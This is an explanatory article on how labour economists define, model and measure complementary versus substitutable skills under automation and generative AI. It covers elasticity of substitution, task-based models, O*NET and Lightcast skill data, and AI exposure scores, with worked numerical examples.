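# Complementary and substitutable skills under automation: how economists define, measure and dispute them

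## What are complementary and substitutable skills?

Labour economists call skills complementary or substitutable according to how machines change their value. A skill is complementary if employers want it more, or pay more for it, as machines become better, cheaper or more widely used. It is substitutable if demand or pay for it falls as machines take over the tasks it is used for. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) recount in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* that economists in the early 2000s were already arguing that computers replace people in routine tasks and support them in abstract ones. Generative AI has revived the subject because it writes, translates and summarises, which few people considered routine work.

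### Tasks, skills and occupations

A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as drafting a letter or adding up a column of figures. A skill is a capability that a worker uses to perform tasks, and one skill can serve many of them. Arithmetic, for example, is used to add up figures, check invoices and estimate tax bills. An occupation, such as accountant, is a category of jobs with similar sets of tasks. Economists distinguish the three because machines perform tasks, so the effect of automation on a skill or an occupation depends on which tasks machines perform and which people still do.

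Suppose an accountant adds up a client's ledgers by hand. The work requires at least two skills: quick, accurate arithmetic, and the judgement to notice that a total looks wrong or to decide how to treat an unusual expense. If the firm then buys calculators, which add faster than any person, it no longer needs to hire for arithmetic, and that skill loses value. Judgement becomes more valuable, because an accountant who no longer spends the morning adding can review several times as many accounts, so each hour of judgement brings in more money.

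Demand for judgement depends on how the firm's clients respond when accounts become cheaper. If they order many more, the firm needs more judgement than before. If they order the same number, the firm can do the work with fewer accountants, and demand for judgement may fall along with demand for arithmetic. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), makes the same point about technology in general. Higher productivity lowers prices, and employment can grow when customers respond by buying much more.

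### Automation, augmentation and what follows from them

Automation means that a machine performs a task that a worker used to perform, while augmentation means that a machine helps a worker perform a task. An observer can usually tell which is happening by watching somebody work. Substitution and complementarity describe what happens afterwards to the value of a skill, so the observer has to look at the labour market to identify them.

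del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrate substitution with self-checkout machines and cashiers. A shop can easily use the machine in place of the person, so even a small improvement in the machine can move a lot of work away from people. Their example of complementarity is the pilot who flies with an autopilot, where a better machine makes the person more valuable.

Automation can complement a skill, as the calculator did when it automated addition and raised the value of judgement. Augmentation can hurt people who already hold a skill. Suppose a program helps a newly qualified lawyer draft contracts almost as well as a colleague with twenty years of practice. The program has replaced nobody, and the new lawyer is better off, but the older lawyer's drafting is no longer scarce and will probably earn less. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also describe, a technology can push wages down by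 making expert skills accessible to more people, which enlarges the pool of qualified applicants. They still describe such a technology as one that complements workers. Many authors use "complementary" in this looser way, to mean only that the machine helps, so readers have to check whether the researchers looked at demand and pay at all.

The same caution applies to exposure, a score for how much a technology could affect a task, skill or occupation, whether by replacing the worker or by helping. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that better-paid occupations tend to score higher on exposure to AI, but that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for those workers.

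### What employers ask for and what they pay

Economists cannot observe the value of a skill directly, so they infer it from demand and pay. They measure demand by how often employers ask for the skill, for instance the share of job advertisements that mention it. They measure the pay premium by how much more a job that requires the skill offers than a similar job that does not. The premium is harder to measure because employers offer one salary for a whole job. Researchers therefore compare jobs that are alike in other respects (occupation, experience, education) and attribute the remaining difference in pay to the skill.

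The signs often agree, because when employers want more of a skill and workers are slow to acquire it, advertisements mention it more and the jobs that require it pay better. The signs differ when supply of the skill matters more than demand. Almost all employers want punctuality, but they rarely pay extra for it because most applicants can offer it. A rare skill can pay well even if few firms ask for it.

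*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows the two signs moving in opposite directions, though for whole occupations and with employment in place of advertisements. It compares two groups of American clerks whose work computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Employment of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Employment of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

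Their explanation depends on which tasks the computers removed. A later essay for general readers, *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), describes how accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left the clerks with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people could do this work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, handheld scanners and management systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training. Many more people could do the counting and stocking that remained, and the newcomers held wages down. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations: wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the less expert tasks, and the opposite happened where it removed the more expert ones. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because customers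 needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became.

The accounting clerk's remaining skills fit both definitions, because pay for them rose, which makes them complementary, while the number of jobs using them fell, which makes them substitutable. A researcher who looks only at pay will therefore classify them differently from one who counts only jobs, and neither will have made a mistake. The problem extends beyond clerks and the twentieth century. *Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) found that employers ask for five of seven supposedly complementary groups of skills more often in AI-related jobs, but it detected higher pay for only one of them, resilience.

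### Where the skill labels come from

To count or price a skill, a researcher needs a list of skills and a record of which jobs require them. Much of this data comes from O*NET, a public database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and Lightcast, a company that extracts skills from online job postings. The two record skills so differently that the choice between them can affect the result.

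The current version of the database, O*NET 31.0, came out in August 2026 and contains ratings of 35 skills for 910 occupations. Ten are "essential skills", which O*NET's *Essential Skills* describes as skills that most jobs need, such as reading, writing and mathematics. The other 25 are "transferable skills", which people can carry from one job to another. O*NET's *Browse by Transferable Skills* lists decision-making, programming and the repair of machines among them. This division dates from a reorganisation of the database in May 2026, so older studies use different names for the same 35 skills.

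For each occupation, eight trained analysts read a description of the work and rate every skill on two scales, defined in O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*. Importance, from 1 to 5, measures how much the skill matters to the occupation. Level, from 0 to 7, measures how much of the skill the occupation demands. The O*NET website converts both to a range of 0 to 100 so that users can compare them. An importance of 3 becomes 50, and a level of 5 becomes 71.

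O*NET rates a skill's importance and level separately because two occupations can both rely on a skill but need it at different levels. Speaking is important to both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers argue before judges and juries, so their level is 70 and the paralegals' is 54. Each level scale has examples to show what its scores mean. O*NET defines critical thinking as using logic and reasoning to identify the strengths and weaknesses of competing solutions or conclusions. Its *Critical Thinking* page puts judging an employee's excuse for lateness at 28, dealing with customer complaints at 57, and writing a legal brief against a federal law at 85.

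Researchers download the ratings as a table of averages. In the sample rows of O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), which cover mechanics who service farm equipment, speaking averages 3.12 for importance and 3.00 for level, and negotiation averages 2.00 and 1.50. Each average comes with a standard error, which reflects how much the eight analysts disagreed. If at least six of the eight give a skill the lowest importance rating, the database marks its level as not relevant. Researchers often combine the two scales into one number. Cantarella and colleagues, for example, weight level by importance to measure the proficiency an occupation requires.

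These ratings don't cover pay or the number of vacancies, so researchers have to add that data from other sources. They also describe an occupation as a whole, so a trainee and a head of department with the same job title get the same score. The ratings change slowly, and the August 2026 release included new skill ratings for 157 occupations and left the others unchanged.

Lightcast collects job postings from more than 220,000 websites worldwide and removes duplicates, first within each site and then across sites over a 60-day period, according to a data overview from Cal State LA (2026). Its software then searches each posting for skills. Every skill has one official name, and Lightcast has trained its English-language models to recognise abbreviations, aliases and older names for it, so a skill gets the same label even when employers use different words for it. Each posting becomes a record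 with a job title, an occupation, a list of skills and, where the employer gives one, a salary.

Lightcast has more than 35,000 possible skill labels, according to its *Universal Standard*, compared with 35 in the O\*NET ratings. Lightcast's *Skills* also defines a skill more broadly, including familiarity with a subject or tool if a person acquired it through education or experience. It calls a skill "specialized" if mainly a subset of occupations requires it (hotel management, for example) and "common" if it appears across many occupations and industries (communication and Microsoft Excel, for example). Because there are so many labels, researchers usually group related ones into a skill cluster, such as "analytical thinking", and treat the cluster as a single category. The researchers, not Lightcast, decide which clusters are complementary.

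Lightcast data record whether a job posting carries a skill label, but not the level of skill required. Advertisements for a barrister and a receptionist may both carry the label "communication", although the barrister needs far more of it. The O*NET level scale records that difference. However, because postings have dates and come from particular employers, Lightcast data can show demand for a skill rising from one year to the next, or two firms asking for different skills in the same occupation.

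### Two disputes

Economists disagree about how to classify broad skills, and critical thinking is the hardest case. Its classification matters because so many jobs call for it. When the Oregon Employment Department's *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics* listed the three most important skills for each of the state's 15 fastest-growing occupations, critical thinking tied for third among the skills listed most often. Researchers have classified it both ways. The case for calling it complementary is that somebody has to check what a machine produces, and the need for checking grows with the output. It can also be called substitutable, because language models now weigh arguments and spot weak conclusions themselves. The disagreement is harder to settle because the label is so broad. Judging an excuse for lateness and judging a constitutional challenge both count as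 critical thinking, but machines may take over the tasks that involve them at very different times.

The other dispute is about whether any skill, broad or narrow, has the same classification in all occupations. Autor and Thompson give reasons for doubt. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a central, expert task for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads well therefore frees the professor for more valuable work but makes the assistant easier to replace. If they are right, whether proofreading is substitutable depends on the occupation. Most attempts to sort skills nevertheless assign each one to a single group. Mäkelä and colleagues, for instance, fixed their complementary and substitutable clusters in advance, based on earlier research, and applied them to every occupation. That is a reasonable shortcut if automation affects a skill similarly in most of the jobs that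 use it, but misleading if the effects often differ between jobs, as they do for proofreading.

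## How does economic theory tell a complement from a substitute?

Economists can see from demand and pay how a machine has affected a skill, but only afterwards. To predict the effect, they model how a firm combines machines with people and work out what the firm would do if the machines improved.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. The British economist John Hicks introduced it in 1932. If σ is 2 and wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 2% more machines per worker. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, defines it at constant output, so it describes how a firm makes its product and leaves out any change in how much it sells.

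If σ is zero, the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A bus needs one driver however cheap buses become. If σ is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable and the firm buys whichever is cheaper. Most pairs of inputs fall between these extremes. When machines become cheaper, a firm buys more of them but pays less for each, so its spending on machines can rise or fall relative to its wage bill. It rises if σ is above 1, falls if σ is below 1, and stays the same if σ is exactly 1.

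Early growth models assumed a σ of 1. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recount, this fixed the division of income between workers and the owners of capital, so the models could not account for the fall in labour's share of income in advanced economies since the 1980s. Economists therefore turned to a production function (an equation that links inputs to output) that allows other values:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

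Y is output, L is labour, K is machines, and α is the weight on labour. The number ρ can take any value below 1, so σ can take any value above zero.

The value of σ for AI is uncertain. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies, cites an estimate by Oberfield and Raval of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States. That estimate covers traditional capital, such as machinery and buildings, and there is no strong reason to expect AI to have the same elasticity.

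### Two tests for a complement

Economists use a quantity test and a price test to decide whether two inputs are complements. Two inputs are q-complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other, meaning the extra output from one more unit of that other input. For output Y, labor L and capital K, this condition is a positive cross-partial derivative, ∂²Y/∂L∂K > 0, which Saylor Academy's *Profit Maximization* uses to define a complement. Two inputs are p-complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other when output is held constant. If demand for the other falls, they are p-substitutes.

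The same workers and machines can count as complements under one test but not the other. Suppose a workshop's daily output of chairs equals the square root of the product of the number of workers and the number of machines, so σ is 1. With 100 workers and 100 machines it makes 100 chairs, and one more worker would add about half a chair. With 100 workers and 400 machines it makes 200 chairs, and one more worker would add about one chair. The extra machines double the marginal product of labour, so workers and machines are q-complements.

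For the price test, suppose a worker and a machine each cost $100 a day, and the price of a machine then falls to $25. The cheapest way to make 100 chairs changes from 100 workers with 100 machines to 50 workers with 200 machines. The workshop uses half as many workers to make the same number of chairs, so workers and machines are p-substitutes.

The quantity test holds the number of workers constant and lets output grow, while the price test holds output constant and lets the number of workers change. Hamermesh shows that the two tests always conflict in this way when a firm has only two inputs and doubling both doubles its output. If the firm makes the same number of chairs as before, extra machines can only reduce the work left for people.

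With three or more inputs, two of them can be p-complements. Hamermesh's survey concludes that skilled labour and physical capital are. When machinery becomes cheaper, a firm that keeps its output constant hires more skilled workers and must use less of some other input, usually unskilled labour. Skilled and unskilled workers may be both p-substitutes and q-complements. In Hamermesh's illustration, a payroll tax that makes skilled workers more expensive leads firms to hire more unskilled ones, but a rise in the number of graduates raises unskilled wages because unskilled workers become relatively scarce.

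The right test depends on how easily people can supply the skill. If many workers can learn it quickly, a new machine changes how many people are employed but hardly affects their pay. If the number of skilled workers is fixed, the machine changes their pay rather than employment. This is one reason the number of job advertisements and the pay premium can lead to different conclusions about the same skill.

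### When customers buy more

Demand for labour also depends on how customers respond to lower prices, as it did with the accountant's clients. In the workshop, the cost of a chair falls from $200 to $100. If customers then buy twice as many chairs, the workshop must make 200 a day and needs 100 workers, as many as before the machines became cheaper. If they buy four times as many, it needs 200 workers. If they buy only 41% more, it needs about 71. Economists use the term "scale effect" for the change in employment that comes from selling more.

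In Hamermesh's formula for the combined result, a 1% change in the price of machines changes demand for labour by (1 − s)(σ − η) per cent, where s is labour's share of costs and η is the percentage by which sales rise when the product's price falls by 1%. Cheaper machines therefore reduce demand for labour if σ is larger than η and increase it if η is larger. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same condition to whole occupations and calls it the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when each use requires less of it.

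Economists use the terms "gross substitutes" and "gross complements" when they include the scale effect, as UC Davis' *4B. Cross-wage Elasticity* does. Hamermesh advises including it for a single firm or industry, which can expand at the expense of others. He advises leaving it out for a whole economy at full employment, where output cannot grow much. A skill may therefore be a gross complement in a booming industry and still lose value across the economy.

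Models of AI often treat a σ of 1 as the dividing line. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, AI and labour are gross substitutes above 1 and gross complements below it. That rule is correct if customers' total spending stays the same when prices fall (η = 1), but other assumptions move the line. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises the marginal product of labour as long as ρ is less than 1 − α, where α now stands for ordinary capital's share of income. If that share is a third, the line is at a σ of 3. An AI system with a σ of 2 would then lower the value of labour in the first model and raise it in the second, so an estimate of σ alone isn't enough to classify it.

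### Why helping a worker may not raise the worker's pay

The standard model of skills and wages, which economists call the canonical model, has two groups of workers, skilled and unskilled, and no separate machines. Technology appears only as the productivity of each group, A_H for the skilled and A_L for the unskilled. In this model σ measures how readily firms swap skilled workers for unskilled ones. If H and L are the numbers of workers and both groups have equal weight in production, their relative wage is:

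w_H / w_L = (A_H / A_L)^((σ − 1)/σ) × (H / L)^(−1/σ)

The last term describes supply. When skilled workers become more numerous, their relative wage falls. The term before it describes technology. Suppose a new program doubles every skilled worker's productivity while the number of workers in each group stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, and the relative wage of skilled workers rises by 41%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the same doubling of productivity halves their relative wage.

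The results differ because doubling skilled workers' productivity has two opposite effects on their pay. Each skilled worker produces twice as much, which raises the worker's value to the firm, but skilled work also becomes twice as plentiful, which lowers the price of each unit. If firms can easily use skilled work in place of unskilled, they find uses for the additional supply and its price falls only a little. If they need the two in nearly fixed proportions, they soon have more skilled work than they can use, and the shortage of unskilled work limits output.

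The table shows the wages that result if both groups earn $20 an hour before the program arrives.

| σ between skilled and unskilled workers | Skilled wage after | Unskilled wage after | Skilled relative to unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $17.78 | $35.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | $28.28 | $28.28 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | $31.61 | $25.93 | 1.22 |
| 2 | $34.14 | $24.14 | 1.41 |
| 4 | $37.09 | $22.05 | 1.68 |

With a σ of 0.5, skilled workers earn less than before, even though the program replaced none of them and doubled what each can do. The program augments their skill but does not complement it. In this example the skilled wage falls only if σ is below about 0.57, which is quite low. If σ is between 0.57 and 1, skilled workers earn more than before but less than unskilled workers. Similarly, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how a technology that makes workers more efficient can reduce the number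 of jobs if strong complementarity with other inputs prevents firms from expanding output.

For workers with and without a college education, the evidence favours the lower rows of the table. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy's 1992 study of American wages implied a σ of about 1.4. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024) combined 682 estimates from 77 studies and, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish some results more than others, estimated a σ of about 4. Both values imply that a technology that helps only graduates raises their relative pay. If it doubles their productivity, their relative pay rises by 22% with the lower σ and by 68% with the higher one.

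Those estimates describe broad groups of workers, but narrower skills within one workplace may be much harder to substitute for one another. An operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and extra anaesthetists can't do the surgeon's work. A device that lets one anaesthetist supervise two operations would probably reduce a hospital's demand for anaesthetists unless the hospital could also find more surgeons, theatres and patients.

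### Tasks in place of skill groups

In the canonical model, technology can make workers more productive but never takes work away from them. The unskilled wage rises in every row of the table, which is a weakness when economists want to study workers who lose out. In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and David Autor also objected that the model could not explain why advanced economies had lost middle-skill jobs in factories and offices.

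Acemoglu and Autor proposed a model that starts from tasks. Making a product requires many tasks, and firms give each one to the type of worker, or the machine, that can do it most cheaply. When machines improve, they take over some tasks and leave others to people. Acemoglu and Autor assumed that computers took over routine tasks, which medium-skilled workers had mostly done. In this model, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between two groups of workers results from which tasks each group can do, so it may change when machines become able to do a new task.

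In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separate three effects of technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for the remaining human tasks when automation lowers costs and firms sell more. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

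A hypothetical translation agency shows how these effects reach particular skills. Its work consists of ten tasks, and it spends a tenth of its revenue on each. Four tasks require drafting skill, four require checking skill, and machines do the other two. On revenue of $1,000 a day, the agency pays drafters $400 and checkers $400. A new program then takes over two of the drafting tasks. If revenue stayed at $1,000, drafters' total pay would fall to $200 and checkers would still earn $400, so the displacement would fall entirely on drafting.

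But cheaper translation attracts more customers. If the agency's revenue rises by 25%, to $1,250, drafters earn $250 and checkers $500. Checkers have gained from the productivity effect. Drafters have recovered a little, but revenue would have to double for them to earn as much as before. A new task, such as correcting the program's characteristic mistakes, may then replace one of the machines' old tasks. If the new task uses checking skill, this reinstatement effect raises checkers' earnings to half of revenue, or $625.

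In this model a skill is substitutable if it mainly serves tasks that machines take over, and complementary if it mainly serves tasks that remain or appear. The gain to complementary skills depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the workers it replaces. A program that is only slightly cheaper than the drafters still displaces them, but it hardly lowers the agency's prices, so it brings in few new customers to pay for checking. Economists call such machines "so-so" technologies.

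Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate these effects for the American economy. They attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They also conclude that new tasks always raise the demand for labour and its share of income. That result concerns labour as a whole, so the demand for drafting skills may not rise if the new tasks all require checking.

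Workers who lose tasks also compete for other workers' tasks. Drafters who can learn to check will apply for checking jobs, so checkers' pay may rise by less than the agency's revenue would suggest, or even fall. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) measures these effects with a propagation matrix, a table of how much one group's loss of tasks affects other groups' wages. The paper also treats technology that augments labour separately from automation and new tasks. A single piece of software can combine all three, so a skill may gain from one feature and lose from another.

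### Complementarity between skills

Many researchers use "complementarity" for a relation between two skills, with no machine involved. Logo design and illustration are complementary in this sense because a graphic designer who can do both is worth more than the sum of what each skill is worth alone. Logo design and Korean translation are both valuable, but having one adds little to the value of the other.

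Stephany and Teutloff (2022), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, study 962 skills on a large online freelance platform. The data include a decade of skill profiles for about 25,000 workers, according to *Skills to 'race with the machines'* (2024), the two researchers' summary for the German research institute HIIG. They link two skills in a network if a worker has used both, and estimate how much each skill adds to a worker's wage after controlling for occupation, experience and other characteristics. A skill adds more if it combines with many other skills, and if those skills are varied and valuable. The gain also depends on what the worker already knows, and most skills pay best alongside skills of a different type.

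AI skills raised freelancers' wages by 21% on average. The premium was 40% for machine learning and 38% for TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, but only 8% for Python and 5% for Java, which are general programming languages. Stephany and Teutloff attribute the high average to rising demand and to the number, variety and value of the skills that AI skills combine with. The premium applies to skills for building and using AI, so it does not measure how better AI changes the value of writing or design. The estimates may also partly reflect ability, since freelancers who learn machine learning might earn more anyway. Controls for workers' characteristics reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it.

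A skill can complement many other skills and still be replaceable by a machine. Translation combines well with law, marketing and technical writing, but a program may take it over. A pilot's ability to handle an aircraft combines with far fewer skills, but an autopilot makes it more valuable.

The two senses are connected because a machine that does the work of one skill cheaply can raise the value of the skills used alongside it, as the calculator did for the accountant's judgement. Models of skill bundles build on this connection. One example is the O-ring model, in which one badly done task can spoil the whole product.

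The skills of different people can also be complements. Lei, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuilding Startups*, call workers' skills complementary if their joint contribution exceeds the sum of what each would contribute alone. They write that economists detect this either by estimating a production function or by looking for things that often occur together. They take the second approach, looking for pairs of distinct skills that startups in the same industry frequently use together. In their sample of 2,286 startups, a one-standard-deviation increase in remote job postings raised the complementarity score of a firm's workforce by 13.4%.

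Their requirement that the skills be distinct helps exclude near-substitutes, such as two programming languages, which also often appear together. Even so, frequent pairing is indirect evidence of complementarity. Two skills may appear together because the same university course teaches both or because almost every job requires them, even if neither makes the other more productive.

### The data that each definition needs

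To estimate any of the machine-related definitions, a researcher needs information about the machines as well as about the workers.

| What the researcher wants to know | Data needed |
|---|---|
| σ between a machine and a skill | Hours of skilled work, quantity of machines, and the price of each |
| Whether they are q-complements | Quantity of machines and pay for the skill, with the amounts of other inputs |
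| Whether they are p-complements | Price of machines and hours of skilled work, with output |
| Displacement, productivity and reinstatement | Tasks that machines perform, with wages and output by industry |
| Complementarity between skills | Skills that workers use together, ideally with their pay |

Hamermesh explains that, in the simplest case, a researcher plots the ratio of workers to machines against their relative price, both in logarithms. The steepness of the line measures the elasticity of substitution, σ, only if something outside the firm changed the price, such as a tax or a fall in the cost of chips. If wages and employment both rose because business was good, the line would reflect the strength of business instead.

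The wage data are also imperfect. Employers need to know what another hour of work costs, but official statistics usually report average earnings, which change when the mix of workers changes.

Another difficulty is the number of elasticities. The 35 skills in the O\*NET ratings form 595 pairs, each of which could have its own σ, and Lightcast's 35,000 labels form more than 600 million. A researcher can reduce the number by extending the production function above to many inputs, but this gives every pair the same σ, which rules out the differences the researcher set out to find. More flexible equations let σ vary from pair to pair but require a separate price or quantity for every skill.

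Job postings don't record how many hours of a skill the employer wants, how many machines it uses, what they cost or how much the firm produces. Researchers therefore usually take AI skills in an employer's postings as a sign that it uses AI, then compare how often other skills appear and how well the jobs pay. They can measure complementarity between skills fairly directly, but for a skill and a machine they observe only the net result of substitution, scale and supply.

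The choice between counts and shares can even reverse that result. Suppose a firm posts 100 job advertisements, 40 of which require checking. After it adopts AI, its sales grow and it posts 200, of which 70 require checking. The number that require checking has risen by 75%, but their share has fallen from 40% to 35%. Checking is therefore complementary to AI when measured by the count, which includes the effect of the firm's growth, and substitutable when measured by the share, which removes most of that effect.

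## How do researchers predict which skills machines will replace?

Researchers have no past data from which to estimate an elasticity of substitution for a new machine, so they predict its effects by comparing what it can do with what jobs require. Most rate tasks or whole occupations first, then draw conclusions about skills.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, recall that economists once summarised the skill demands of an occupation by the average education of its workers. That measure could show that graduates were gaining ground, but not why. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked instead at what computers do. In their account, a computer follows explicit rules, so it can take over a task if a programmer can write down every step. They called such tasks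 routine, whether or not they are dull or frequent. Driving a truck through traffic is an everyday task, but it wasn't routine in this sense because nobody in 2003 could have written down all the rules for it.

In "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into five categories and measured each with a rating from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the US Department of Labor later replaced with O\*NET.

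| Category | Examples | Rating used as the measure | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Calculation, record-keeping | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Replace workers |
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting | Finger dexterity | Replace workers |
| Non-routine analytic | Medical diagnosis, legal writing | Mathematical requirements | Make workers more valuable |
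| Non-routine interactive | Selling, managing others | Direction, control and planning | Make workers more valuable |
| Non-routine manual | Truck driving, cleaning | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Little effect |

The ratings are rough stand-ins for the categories. Finger dexterity, for example, matters to surgeons as well as to assembly workers.

The predictions come from a small model of production:

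Q = (R + C)^(1 − γ) × N^γ

In the equation Q = (R + C)^(1−γ) N^γ, Q is output, R is routine labour, C is the routine work that computers do, N is non-routine labour, and γ is the weight on non-routine labour, between 0 and 1. Because the equation adds R and C, computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes, and the routine wage must match the price of computing. The elasticity between routine and non-routine work is 1, so cheaper computing raises the marginal product of non-routine workers, which makes them q-complements of computers. If γ is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine wage. Some routine workers then move into non-routine jobs.

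To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane combined the ratings with American employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries, occupations and education groups that computerised did less routine cognitive and manual work and more non-routine cognitive work. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the explained shift came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a fixed score for each occupation would miss.

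Later evidence fit the routine-task account less well. Cantarella and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Paul Beaudry and co-authors, who found that after the technology bust of the early 2000s, high-skilled workers moved into less skilled jobs and displaced less educated workers. Demand for non-routine cognitive work no longer grew as the account predicts, even though computers kept getting cheaper.

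David Deming added social skills to the account in 2017. Team members can each do the work they are best at, but dividing the work takes coordination. Social skills make coordination easier, so teams with these skills gain more from specialising. Deming argued that computers were poor at reading people's intentions and reacting to them, so this part of the work stayed with humans. He measured this part by averaging four O\*NET ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness.

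Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew strongly in jobs that required both. These findings narrowed the earlier rule that computers make non-routine analytic work more valuable, because many of the shrinking mathematical jobs consisted of such work.

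### Why generative AI broke the rule

The routine-task rule was based on the assumption that somebody has to write down the steps of a task before a machine can do it. A language model instead learns patterns from large collections of text, so it can draft a contract even though nobody has listed the rules for a good one. Being hard to describe therefore no longer protects legal writing, a standard example of non-routine work, from automation.

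Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated what share of the tasks in each American occupation a language model could speed up. On their broadest measure, human raters put the share at 100% for mathematicians and writers, who do the kind of work that the older rule treated as a complement to computers.

They also compared their scores with older ratings of routine work, holding pay and several other measures of automation constant. When an occupation's routine cognitive content was one standard deviation higher, the human raters' exposure score was about 4 percentage points higher, while the same difference in routine manual content went with a score about 11 points lower. Language models don't assemble or sort objects, however repetitive the work, so exposure to them depends more on whether work is cognitive or manual than on whether it is routine.

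### How researchers score exposure

With the old rule in doubt, researchers began scoring the overlap between jobs and particular technologies. In an influential early attempt in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to estimate the probability for the rest. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk. Their scores turned out to be a poor guide to which jobs are exposed to language models. Eloundou and colleagues found a slightly negative relation between the scores and this exposure after controlling for other measures.

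Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from abilities. In O\*NET, an ability is an enduring attribute that influences performance, such as oral comprehension or finger dexterity, while a skill is a capacity that a person develops. In the 2021 version of their method, they took ten applications of AI, including translation and image recognition, and asked online survey workers whether each was related to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. The answers give every ability an exposure score. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how important each ability is to the occupation and what level it requires:

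exposure of occupation k = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Aⱼ is the exposure of ability j, and Lⱼₖ and Iⱼₖ are its level and importance in occupation k. The method assumes that an AI application affects a job through the abilities the job uses, regardless of what the worker does with them. In 2023 the three researchers recalculated the scores for language models alone. Telemarketers scored highest, followed by university teachers of subjects such as literature and history.

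Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks directly, using O\*NET's 19,265 task descriptions and 2,087 broader work activities. Raters labeled an item E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, E2 if the model could do so only with additional software built on it, and E0 if it could not do so even with that software. They then calculated three scores for each occupation: α counts only E1 tasks, β adds half of the E2 tasks, and ζ adds all of them. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, has an α of 30%, a β of 50% and a ζ of 70%.

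Using β, they estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% in occupations where at least half were. Interpreters and translators were near the top, with an α of 76.5% and a β of 82.4% based on human ratings.

Some of the human raters were the researchers themselves and others had reviewed AI output for OpenAI, so few had done the jobs they were rating. GPT-4 also rated the tasks. Humans and GPT-4 gave the same answer about direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their answers was 0.22 for direct exposure but 0.59 for β. They agreed much better about whole occupations than about single tasks.

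### From exposed tasks to exposed skills

To find out which skills exposed occupations use, Eloundou and colleagues related β to O\*NET's importance ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the difference in exposure between occupations where a skill is least important and those where it is most important, holding the other skills constant.

| Skill | Difference in exposure (percentage points) |
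|---|---|
| Programming | +62 |
| Reading comprehension | +47 |
| Writing | +47 |
| Active listening | +21 |
| Mathematics | +16 |
| Speaking | +13 |
| Monitoring | −15 |
| Learning strategies | −21 |
| Science | −23 |

These figures describe the occupations that rely on each skill, not whether a language model can do science or write. The same jobs often require several of these skills. Most scientists, for example, also read and write a great deal, so the negative figure for science is what remains after the calculation accounts for reading and writing. The figure for critical thinking is also negative, although Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* places 59% of the most exposed workers in jobs where fundamental skills such as critical thinking matter most.

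Pew sorted O\*NET's 35 skills into five families and judged each job's exposure to AI by the activities that make up the job. Among workers in the most exposed jobs, 48% were in jobs where analytical skills such as mathematics and programming mattered most. The share was 26% for social skills and 2% for mechanical skills. Some jobs fall under more than one family. The low share for social skills fits Deming's account, and the even lower share for mechanical skills suggests that exposure to AI has little to do with exposure to industrial machinery.

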